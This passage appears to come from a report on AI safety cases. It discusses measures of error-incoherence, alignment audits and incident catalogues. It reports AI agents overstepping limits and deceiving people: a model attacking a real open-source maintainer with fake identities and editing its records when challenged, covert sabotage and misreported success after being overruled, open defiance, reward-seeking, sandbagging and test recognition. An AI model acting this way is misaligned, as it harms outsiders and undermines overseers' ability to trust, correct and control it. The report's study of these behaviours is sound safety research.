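Nobody appears to have repeated these measurements on the models of 2026. The nearest later evidence comes from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models worked on general assistant tasks and simulated customer service, with five runs per task. Even the newest models often succeeded at a task in one run and failed in another. Smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways, which makes their runs vary more.

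These findings fit the picture of capable models that fail erratically, but they don't replicate the earlier study because the measure is different. For a task that a model completes in a share *p* of runs, Rabanser and colleagues calculate outcome consistency as (2p − 1)². Applying both measures to the yes-or-no example, with the harmful act counted as the failure, gives:

| Share of runs with the act (q) | Error-incoherence (1 − q) | Outcome consistency (1 − 2q)² |
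|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, the model is almost perfectly consistent by outcome consistency but almost perfectly incoherent by error-incoherence. The two differ because outcome consistency covers all the runs, most of which went well, while error-incoherence describes only the make-up of the error. Anyone who calls a model "inconsistent" in a safety case should state which measure they mean.

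Rabanser and colleagues also chose not to evaluate whether the models' values matched their developers' intentions. A model that books the wrong flight in two runs out of five is unreliable at booking flights, but this is little evidence about whether its misaligned acts share an aim.

### Criticisms and replies

The most detailed criticism came from a LessWrong post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, which argued that Hägele and colleagues had given "incoherence" a narrow technical meaning, then drawn conclusions that depended on the ordinary one. By the technical definition, a broken model that always gives the same answer is extremely coherent, a point Sohl-Dickstein accepted. Another member of the research team replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name, and that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment.

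The team then changed its wording from "incoherence" in the conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* to "error-incoherence" in the later version of the paper. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the accompanying blog post, which the team had written much more hastily than the paper, and revised it to make clear that the measure concerns only the make-up of error. In the revised post, Hägele and colleagues still treat the results as a piece of evidence that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the coherent pursuit of goals nobody trained for.

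The team member's reply also mentioned a kind of consistency that the study had not measured: whether the errors within a single transcript are related. This matters for a safety case because a misaligned persona that lasts for only one transcript, which Bowman could not rule out, could do damage if that transcript is long. If such a persona appeared in one run out of a hundred, error-incoherence would be 0.99, even if every step in that run served the same harmful plan.

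The LessWrong critic also asked whether anyone should be reassured by a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this would be a much better position to be in, because the model's bad behaviour would be less likely to be consistent across runs or over time. In the yes-or-no example, if the second figure is squared bias, these numbers describe a harmful act that occurs in one run in a thousand. At ten million runs a month, as in the earlier example, that is 10,000 harmful acts a month. Error-incoherence doesn't measure how much harm each act does or whether the acts share a cause, and whether the developer is in a good position depends on both.

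Another dispute concerned scheming, in which a model hides a harmful goal and waits for a chance to act on it. The critic thought the paper had basically assumed that models would not scheme. Sohl-Dickstein disagreed, because a schemer would consistently cause an outcome its developers did not want, and the measure would count that as bias. This is correct if the tests include situations in which the schemer acts. A schemer that behaves well throughout testing produces no harmful acts to analyse, and its ordinary mistakes could be as random as any other model's. The measure therefore offers little protection against a model that is good at recognising when it is being tested.

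The two sides also disagreed about whether larger models are less coherent. The critic argued that larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. Sohl-Dickstein answered that this depends on how one weighs the experiments, since two of the three settings showed a clear link between greater intelligence and greater incoherence. But those two were the 2023 opinion survey and the tiny models that imitated an optimiser. The only setting with language models gave mixed results, so a safety case should not rely on a claim that models become less coherent as they grow.

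Sohl-Dickstein described the link with task length as "extremely robust". Critics mostly accepted that the correlation exists but questioned what it means. Models make more mistakes on harder tasks, but there is no particular reason for them to have more misaligned goals on those tasks. The random share of error would then rise with difficulty even if the risk from misaligned goals stayed the same. Splitting the answers to each question by length addresses part of this problem, but one critic pointed out that a long chain of plausible reasoning can lead to more of the possible answers than a short one. If so, the question itself would make answers more scattered as reasoning got longer, whichever model was answering.

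The same score can also come from several kinds of failure. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another LessWrong post, distinguishes a model that loses track of important information during a long task, one that never looks for the information, and one that has the information but makes a harmful choice anyway. The post proposes repeating the important information just before the decision, or giving the model an explicit way to ask for more. If the harmful act then disappears, the cause was probably confusion or carelessness. If it persists, the developer has more reason to suspect a misaligned drive. The post suggests that losing track is the likely main cause of the incoherence in the study, but offers no experimental results. The tests would still be useful to a developer because, unlike a count of failures, they vary the suspected cause.

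*Utility Engineering* (2025) measured coherence in another way and found that it increases with model size. In its experiments, models chose between pairs of outcomes, and the researchers checked whether the choices were consistent with one another. A model that prefers X to Y and Y to Z, but Z to X, has a preference cycle. Such cycles became much rarer as models grew, and occurred in fewer than 1% of the sampled triples for the largest models. A single scale of value also predicted larger models' choices more accurately than smaller models' choices.

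This is compatible with the findings on errors, because a model can have stable preferences and still make scattered mistakes, like a chess player who always wants to win but blunders in different ways. Preferences are more relevant to the incoherence premise, since a goal that is stable across interactions needs a stable preference. But answers to hypothetical choices are weak evidence about what a model will do when it has tools and a task to finish. A developer who cites error-incoherence to support the premise should at least address the conflicting evidence from preferences.

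### What a safety case can use

A developer who has already found a harmful act can run the same input repeatedly to measure how reliably it produces that act. One run per input isn't enough. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) examined whether models refuse harmful requests consistently. For the small model Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the verdict from many answers 92.5% of the time overall. Agreement was 98.7% when the model always chose its most likely next word and 90.3% at the most random setting tested.

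Detecting rare acts requires far more runs. An act that occurs 1% of the time on a given input has only a 26% chance of appearing in 30 runs, and testers would need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. Hägele and colleagues found that 30 samples gave stable averages over a whole set of questions, but they caution that this does not necessarily hold for individual questions. A safety case needs figures for individual inputs, because a single input that reliably triggers a serious act may matter most.

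Developers also have to choose between repeating inputs and trying new ones. Suppose one input in 10,000 always triggers a harmful act, and the developer can do only 30,000 runs. Testing 1,000 inputs 30 times each has about a 10% chance of including a trigger. Testing 30,000 different inputs once each has about a 95% chance, provided the testers draw them from the same range as real use. A sensible plan is to test widely first to find triggers, then repeat every input that produces a suspicious act to see whether the act is a reliable response or an occasional lapse.

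Even a wide test is usually much smaller than a deployment. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to estimate the risk at a larger scale than the test. The method measures how likely each sampled input is to produce the behaviour, then extrapolates from how quickly the highest probabilities rise as the sample grows. From 1,000 queries, it can forecast the highest probability among 100,000. This suits a safety case better than an average, because much of the risk often comes from the few inputs most likely to trigger the behaviour. But the forecast assumes that the trend continues, which may not hold if the deployment includes a trigger unlike anything in the sample, such as the mention of the sea in the earlier example.

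A developer can also use the split between bias and variance to decide whether redundancy will help. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. Having one copy of a model review another's work can help for the same reason, but only if the copies fail independently. The developer should therefore measure how often the two copies fail together, since a high error-incoherence score for one copy doesn't show this. Averaging is also less practical for agents than for exam questions, because an agent often can't undo an action and try again.

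A high score cannot establish that a model lacks a steady goal. Most of the errors in the study were wrong answers or failed unit tests, which would be common whether or not a model had misaligned drives. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that the method also needs a definite target, which makes it hard to apply to open-ended work or hidden objectives. They add that if training rewards the wrong objective, the resulting bias could dominate as models improve. They believe their tasks were largely free of this problem, so the study offers little reassurance about models that learned to cheat because cheating earned reward.

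A harmful act would count against the incoherence premise if it occurred in nearly every run on some input and persisted when testers reworded the input, supplied any missing information and changed irrelevant details. That would be evidence of a reliable drive in at least one context. If the drive also appeared in other interactions and favoured the same outcome, it would contradict the premise outright.

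The other is a tendency for individually rare acts to share an outcome. Suppose testers collect 40 misaligned acts from unrelated tasks and sort them into ten possible outcomes, each equally likely by chance. Chance alone would give about four acts per outcome. If 12 acts lead to the same outcome, such as the model gaining more access, chance is a poor explanation, because the probability that any of the ten outcomes would reach 12 is below half a percent. Each act might still occur in only 1% of runs on its own input and score 0.99 for error-incoherence. The outcomes are rarely equally likely, since some tasks offer many chances to gain access and few to do anything else. The testers should therefore count the opportunities for each outcome and fix the categories before they read the transcripts.

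## Looking for a consistent drive in audits and incidents

Repeated runs can show how reliably a model does something harmful, but they reveal little about what the model is aiming at. To learn that, a developer has to study what its models did in audits and real incidents, and look for behaviour that scattered lapses would not explain. Five signs would count against the incoherence premise:

1. The model favours the same outcome in settings that have nothing to do with each other.
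2. When something blocks its way, it looks for another route to that outcome.
3. It carries on after learning that the stakes are real.
4. It hides what it is doing, and the hiding helps it reach the outcome.
5. The behaviour returns in later generations of models.

Most of these signs can have innocent explanations. Developers train models to persist, so a model that tries ten ways of fixing a bug is doing what it was trained to do. A model might also hide a mistake without aiming at anything beyond the current task. The most important sign is the same outcome recurring in unrelated settings, because that suggests an aim that outlasts any single task.

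### How an alignment audit works

An alignment audit is an organised search for misaligned behaviour, and AI models now do much of the searching. Lynch and colleagues used an open-source tool called Petri for their summer 2026 case studies. An investigator describes a scenario, such as an agent working inside a company with access to its files and messages. An auditor model acts out the scenario and invents the results of the tested model's actions, so nothing real happens. A third model reads the transcript and sorts the behaviour into categories. People then review the serious cases and vary the scenario to see how the behaviour changes.

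For Opus 4, Anthropic combined an automated auditor with an evaluation from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. It also ran a small test for pro-AI bias in news and used classifiers to search the model's written reasoning for deception and harmful content. The news test is a good example of looking for the same aim in an unrelated setting, since a model with a goal of advancing AI might show pro-AI bias there.

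After the audit, Anthropic was moderately confident that Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals. When Opus 4 or similar earlier models took complicated misaligned actions, they generally left evidence in their reasoning, their choice of actions or the system logs. However, Anthropic disclosed that training had probably discouraged Opus 4 from revealing harmful information in its reasoning, a practice the company moved away from with Sonnet 4.5. The absence of suspicious reasoning is therefore weaker evidence that the model had no such goals, since it could partly reflect that training.

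Anthropic also considered whether a deceptive model could have distorted the audit. It addressed this partly through trials with "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to be misaligned. If auditors can't find a planted flaw in these models, their failure to find one in the real model is little evidence that it has none.

A small number of such trials gives little assurance. If auditors found the planted flaw in ten models out of ten, the 95% lower confidence bound on their detection rate would be only 74%. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones, especially if researchers create them with brief extra training that changes behaviour abruptly.

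The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, audited Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 in simulated scenarios and found no sabotage of research. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, also report no confirmed sabotage, but acknowledge that their scenarios covered only some of the situations a model could meet. UK AISI adds that a model might attempt sabotage only when confident of succeeding. If so, a clean audit of a weak model would be poor evidence about a stronger successor with the same motives.

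By August 2026, Anthropic was claiming that unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment was "very unlikely" in its models. It gave four arguments, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the training of the current models, and the alignment assessment. Anthropic described the misalignment as "unlikely" in two arguments and "somewhat unlikely" in the other two. Four moderate arguments can together support a strong conclusion, but only if they don't all share a weakness. A model's ability to recognise tests would weaken at least two of them, the argument from the alignment assessment and the argument from earlier models, whose record also comes partly from tests.

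Anthropic thinks evaluation awareness only partially undermines its assessment. Mowshowitz replies that it could undermine the assessment quite a bit, and far more if the model is dangerously misaligned. A developer will also tend to influence the results of its audit if it knows what the audit measures, even without training on those measurements directly.

### METR's catalogue of incidents

Audits depend on somebody inventing the right scenario, so a developer also needs evidence from agents doing other work. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. Of these, 18 came from METR's own capability tests, 24 from public documents, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. METR believes that most of the public cases happened during real use.

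METR grades each incident on overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (the steps it took to avoid detection). Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent. Claude Opus 4.7 then scores the incidents within each tier, although seven of them came from its own system card.

Twenty-five of the 44 incidents combined overreach with deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all the incidents.

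These cases show that agents conceal misconduct within a task. The catalogue scores how far each agent went and how well it hid its misconduct, but not what it was trying to achieve. The incoherence premise would be compatible with 25 cases of deception that each had a different aim. To use the catalogue against the premise, someone would have to sort the incidents by outcome and allow for the opportunities in each task.

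The figure of 25 out of 44 also doesn't measure how often agents deceive. METR had found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests and picked the 18 incidents that seemed most interesting after a quick review. Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, which may show only that Anthropic publishes more detail than its competitors. METR left out evaluations designed to elicit misalignment, and says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose. The catalogue would probably not include an agent that successfully erased the evidence.

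### The attack on a real software project

The best-documented incident happened during a UK AISI test in July 2026. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data on a simulated network. The institute had given the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse because it wanted to measure the most the models could do.

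In ten runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, of which Claude Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs, or about one in five.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, submitted the code, and created several fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. It also tried to trick other people's AI coding assistants. When someone publicly challenged the submission, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. Another agent left messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge,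 and later agents reused what it had left behind.

The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. But UK AISI described the margin between failure and success as narrow in several cases, because the outcome had depended on people being vigilant.

The model clearly showed both persistence and concealment here, and nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The test's design contributed to this behavior. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe wrongly that no solution existed within the permitted scope. The institute also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. But Mythos 5 also behaved this way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge properly.

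### What changed when investigators replayed the incident

Mythos 5 had called its targets "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it believed this, the attack resulted from a factual mistake and is weaker evidence about its drives. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested that explanation by replaying the incident in a simulation.

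An agent can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long task it regularly replaces its history with a summary. The investigators took the summary from just before the attack and added information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Then they let Mythos 5 continue for up to 50 turns. In separate runs from the same point, they asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the task.

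After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person. But even with 16 edits, it continued the attack in every sample. When the investigators also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%.

This is strong evidence that Mythos 5 carries on when the stakes are real. However, an explicit prohibition stopped most of the attacks, while information about harm to a real person stopped none. That would better fit a drive to finish the task by any route the instructions seem to leave open than a drive to attack regardless of instructions.

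The investigators also examined how Mythos 5 concluded that the maintainer was simulated, and listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file meant for an AI coding assistant. A human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Every invalid justification they saw favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would let the attack go on.

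Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". Mythos 5 used invalid justifications more often than less capable Claude models, so a general lack of ability doesn't explain them. The investigators think the motivation was probably to complete the assigned task, though they say this is difficult to analyse.

Other models also showed the gap between words and actions seen in Mythos 5. Six of the seven models the investigators compared often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on the question, since the investigators found a clear gap in only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 when they asked just whether the maintainer was real.

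### Four other incidents, and the newer models

Anthropic had already investigated four incidents of its own. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers seven runs by four Claude models, which attacked real systems during tests they had been told were offline. One is the case described earlier, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public repository. Anthropic named two recurring faults, *biased reasoning* (interpreting evidence selectively to justify an action) and *recklessness* (continuing a task even when this could cause harm).

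The models reacted differently to learning that their targets were real:

- Mythos 5 carried on when investigators made it clearer that it was not in a simulation, and stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- An internal research model stopped its attack once it realised that the systems were real. When Anthropic replayed the run, however, the model continued in most of the replays.
- Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often after investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

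Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in these incidents, no coordination between agents, and no attempts to evade oversight. The finding about oversight does not apply to UK AISI's incident, where Mythos 5 edited its own activity when challenged. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts from that incident when it published the August risk report, as the LessWrong post *making sense of the misalignment risk model* points out.

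Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios to find out whether the behaviour was an isolated case. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and examined the reasons the models gave when they stopped before doing so.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
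| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it saw practical obstacles, so its score supports a claim about its ability more than a claim about its motives. A more capable model with the same tendencies might get past those obstacles. OpenAI's later models did attempt more attacks, as UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) also reports. Astra's figure is hard to interpret, though, because in 89% of runs its reasoning described the results it received as fabricated.

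The behaviour appears in several generations of Claude models and then becomes much rarer. Anthropic found a smaller improvement in its own replication. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about why the newer models did better. Anthropic has some evidence that better training helped, because biased reasoning fell on a separate test when it added more alignment exercises to training. But Järviniemi and colleagues found that the newer Claude models were much more likely to suspect an alignment test, while Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from better motives and how much from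 better recognition of tests. Until someone can separate the two, a developer should not treat the lower rates as proof that the drive is gone.

The incident also shows that an audit can badly misjudge how a model will behave in contexts its scenarios leave out. Before release, Anthropic had rated Mythos 5 roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 in behavioural tests. In the later UK AISI scenarios, Mythos 5 scored 60% and Opus 4.8 scored 8%, although Opus 4.8 often ran out of room to continue and might otherwise have scored higher. Anthropic admitted that its audit had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tested the model on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within scope.

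### The case studies of summer 2026

The clearest recent case of covert sabotage comes from a simulation in which Lynch and colleagues placed models in a fictional research project at an AI company. The project's experiment used training to remove a model's internal representations of introspection. The agent had objected out of concern for that model's welfare, and the project lead had overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. In the run they describe most fully, it reported success and admitted the interference only when asked directly.

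Ten of the other eleven models committed no covert sabotage in a combined 200 runs, and Kimi K2.6 committed it in one of 20. Open defiance was more common. Opus 4.6, for example, blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs but told the team. Each of the ten models with no covert sabotage had only 20 runs, so its result is compatible with a true rate of up to 14%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also covertly sabotaged work in other simulated jobs, including one as a cybersecurity agent and one in which it faced shutdown. This comes closer than the hacking incidents to consistent misconduct across unrelated settings, but the model may have had different aims in each job. The scenario described above had given the model an objection and a history of losing the argument. Testers would need to remove that history and see whether Gemini still protected the same thing. The investigators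 had also searched for scenarios likely to produce failures, and had refined this one mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.5.

A second scenario somewhat supports the incoherence premise. GPT-5.5 worked as an assistant to a fictional company founder who was hiding a payment to himself from investors. In one run, it helped mislead the investors and removed the payment from a record; in another, it warned them, against the founder's instructions; and in a third, it refused to send the misleading notice. A steady goal of either helping or exposing the founder would not produce all three. The behaviour is still dangerous, because any of these runs could happen in real use.

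### A drive that ends with its task

In the hacking incidents, Mythos 5 showed a consistent tendency to pursue its task at the expense of outsiders. That description makes the drive the same from run to run, which seems to contradict the incoherence premise. But in each run the model was trying to solve that run's challenge, and nothing in the incidents suggests an aim that continued after the challenge was over.

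The better test is whether success in separate runs would advance the same outcome. A thousand obsessive employees at unrelated firms may do a lot of damage without conspiring. By this test, a drive to finish the task is compatible with the premise so long as the tasks are unrelated. *making sense of the misalignment risk model* similarly interprets Anthropic's August claim to mean that the models are not misaligned beyond trying to do a good job at the task. Mowshowitz worries that Anthropic is too reassured by this.

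One-off harm is still possible, since an agent needs only one obstacle, one harmful way around it and enough skill to succeed. Sustained harm within a single run is also possible. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, long enough for many connected steps. Some tasks also have no natural end, so an agent told to keep a service running, or to keep improving a model's scores, could have a drive that lasts as long as the assignment.

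Many runs can also do damage in the same direction without sharing a long-term goal. Suppose thousands of agents test safety techniques, and each exaggerates its results to finish. The research would be as misleading as if the agents had sabotaged it. Mowshowitz points to failures at OpenAI that led up to an intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face. Most of the harm was incidental, including damage to OpenAI's training pipeline.

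Safeguards such as monitoring, spending limits and permission checks are another common target because they get in the way of many different tasks. Agents with unrelated assignments might therefore each weaken the same check. A developer who sorted those acts by outcome would find that they tended to reduce oversight, and the incoherence premise would fail even though no agent had set out to escape control.

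A drive that really ends with the task gives some protection against harmful actions that bring a benefit only after the task is over. For example, it gives a model little reason to hide a flaw in code for the benefit of a future model, unless hiding the flaw also helps with the current task.

The developer therefore has to check that the model's drive is to complete the task and not to get something that usually comes with it, such as the reward that training gives for a good result. Seeking reward and trying to finish the task lead to much the same behavior in ordinary work, but to different behavior when a model could get a high score without doing the work, perhaps by tampering with the grading. A model that sought reward would have the same aim in every task, and that aim, unlike task completion, could motivate it to interfere with its own future training.

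In an experiment for the August 2026 risk report, Anthropic trained a snapshot of Opus 4.8 to seek reward. Investigators can use a model like this to test whether their audit detects a known drive that spans tasks. If the audit flags the altered snapshot but not the released model, the released model's clean result is stronger evidence against reward-seeking. If the snapshot passes, a clean result is almost no evidence. Even if the audit catches the snapshot, it could miss a drive that appears by accident, because one that researchers train on purpose may be stronger and easier to see. From its experience with adversarial training, Anthropic concluded only that unknown severe pervasive misalignment was "somewhat unlikely".

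Testers can also vary the task, for example by running the same scenario with no way to stop, with a way to give up without penalty, and with the task already complete. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it couldn't abort its task, so a simple way out might sometimes prevent the harm. A model that keeps going after the task is complete is pursuing something other than the task.

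### How much a clean sample can rule out

A developer that finds no sign of a consistent drive will want to know how rare such a drive could still be. Suppose testers examine 10,000 independent runs and find no case of it. If the true rate per run is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)^10,000. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^10,000 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ 10,000

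More generally, the bound is about three divided by the number of runs. At ten million runs a month, as in the earlier example, a bound of three in 10,000 allows up to 3,000 cases a month. To bring the bound down to one case a month, testers would need about 30 million clean runs.

The calculation also assumes that testers recognise every case they see. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to about six in 10,000. They might notice a much smaller share if the model conceals the drive, and they can estimate that share only by planting cases and counting how many they find.

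More seriously, the tests have to resemble real use. Suppose the model recognises 90% of the tests and acts on the drive only when it does not recognise a test. Only 1,000 of the 10,000 runs are informative, and the bound rises to three in 1,000. If the model never mistakes real work for a test, this bound allows up to 30,000 cases a month. If it recognises every test, the clean sample provides no bound.

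The same problem arises when the tests leave out a situation. Suppose one real run in 1,000 involves a context that the testers never tried, and the drive appears in every such run. The developer would have 10,000 cases a month, more than three times the upper bound that its sample seemed to support. A larger sample of the same tests would still miss that context, so it would only make the bound look more precise.

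Searching records of past model behavior avoids some of these problems. After its incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the four known incidents and nothing else as severe. Those incidents involved seven runs, or about one in 70 million of the transcripts. In UK AISI's test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about one run in five. The settings differed, but the contrast shows why a developer should report separate rates for the contexts where a drive is most likely to appear. The scan also looked for only one kind of incident, so it could easily have missed a model that sabotaged its work without using the internet.

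## Testing whether a model could carry out a harmful plan unaided

Even if audits find no consistent drive, a model may occasionally attempt something harmful, and the damage then depends on whether it can carry out the attempt. To support the incapability premise, a developer has to turn the broad claim that the model could not do serious harm into something a test can measure. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works out the steps for cyberattacks, and most of them carry over to other harms.

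### From a harm to a test score

Goemans and colleagues start with the claim that an AI model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and break it down into risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In their main example, a person with no hacking skill uses the AI to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The developer tests at least the easiest risk models, because an AI that can't help with simple attacks is unlikely to help with harder ones.

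The list of risk models may leave out new kinds of attack. To cover this gap, Goemans and colleagues have the developer watch for new attacks after release and keep a plan for taking the model offline. They acknowledge that harm could happen faster than the developer can respond, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. The developer may also misjudge which attacks are easiest, since some things that are hard for people are easy for a model.

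Next, the developer turns each risk model into proxy tasks. Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must find a hidden string in a practice system. To interpret the scores, the developer needs to know how people at different skill levels perform on the same exercises, either from experiments or expert estimates.

A proxy can be wrong if a developer under pressure to release picks exercises that its model happens to be bad at. Separate scores may also miss what the model can do by combining skills, and the exercises may leave out a whole route to the harm. In the UK AISI incident, for example, Mythos 5 used fake identities to pressure a human maintainer, a tactic that an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise would not measure.

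The developer then runs the tests and compares the scores with a threshold. For elicitation, Goemans and colleagues recommend repeatedly improving the prompts, tools and training on a separate practice set, until the model no longer fails for avoidable reasons and further effort brings little improvement. Even then, somebody may build better tools after the test. A developer can follow public leaderboards to see what others achieve with similar models, but some people will keep their improvements private. A government's hackers might also have training data that the testers lack. In both cases, Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the threshold low enough that a later improvement would not make the model dangerous.

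Sandbagging can also produce a low score. Training on worked examples gives some protection, since it is hard for a model to keep failing while learning to imitate successes. However, the training might not work if, for instance, the examples show a method that doesn't suit the model. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought models at the time were very unlikely to be able to sandbag, and considered sandbagging less relevant to a safety case about human misuse.

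Under the incapability premise, the possible attacker is the model itself, and a model with a reason to attack also has a reason to hide its ability. Goemans and colleagues left threats from AI systems acting autonomously to later research.

They also note that their template treats each claim as either true or false, and suggest attaching probabilities. Suppose a developer is 90% confident in each of four claims: that it chose the right risk models, that the proxies are good, that elicitation was thorough, and that the model did not sandbag. If the four are independent, the developer should be only about 66% confident that all four hold.

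A developer can sometimes simplify the argument by finding one step that every version of the plan requires and the model can't do. Without such a step, the developer has to rely on the model failing at some point in the plan, and that protection can disappear quickly as the model improves. If a plan has five independent steps and the model has a 50% chance of completing each, it completes the plan about 3% of the time. At 90% per step, it completes the plan about 59% of the time.

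### How the time horizon depends on the success rate

For long plans, the most widely used measure of general ability is the time horizon, which researchers at METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation calculates it. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, which mainly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then gets six runs at each task. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a person needs:

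chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *k* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

The required success rate makes an enormous difference. For OpenAI's GPT-5, METR's figures, which a LessWrong user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two values give a *k* of about 0.8, and extending the curve in both directions gives:

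| Success rate | Length of task for GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 99% | 30 seconds |
| 95% | 4 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes (METR's figure) |
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes (METR's figure) |
| 20% | 12.5 hours |
| 5% | 85 hours |

The rows without METR's figures are rough estimates. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks would distort the result.

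Someone writing a safety case often needs the bottom of the table, whereas someone who wants to use GPT-5 for dependable work will look at the top. If failed attempts go unnoticed, a model can keep trying, so a 5% chance of completing a two-week project is not reassuring. The top of the table matters for a safety case when the first failure would alert someone, because the model then has to succeed on its first attempt.

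The time horizon is also an average over different tasks. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A harmful task of that length could therefore be one the model always completes. A developer can use the time horizon to follow general progress, but still has to test the model on the harmful tasks themselves.

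METR also finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a monitoring team could have much less than 12 hours to notice sabotage that would take a person 12 hours.

### From tens of minutes to the end of the scale

The "tens of minutes" in the pilot report was consistent with Opus 4's 80% horizon of 20 minutes, which tdo also reports. By late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about five hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, but by March thought that forecast was much too conservative.

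The figure for Opus 4.6 has a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks long enough to separate the best models, and it had often estimated the human times for those tasks instead of measuring them. It had enlarged the task suite in January, but acknowledged that even the new version had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do (METR, 2026). In May, when it added an early version of Mythos Preview, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

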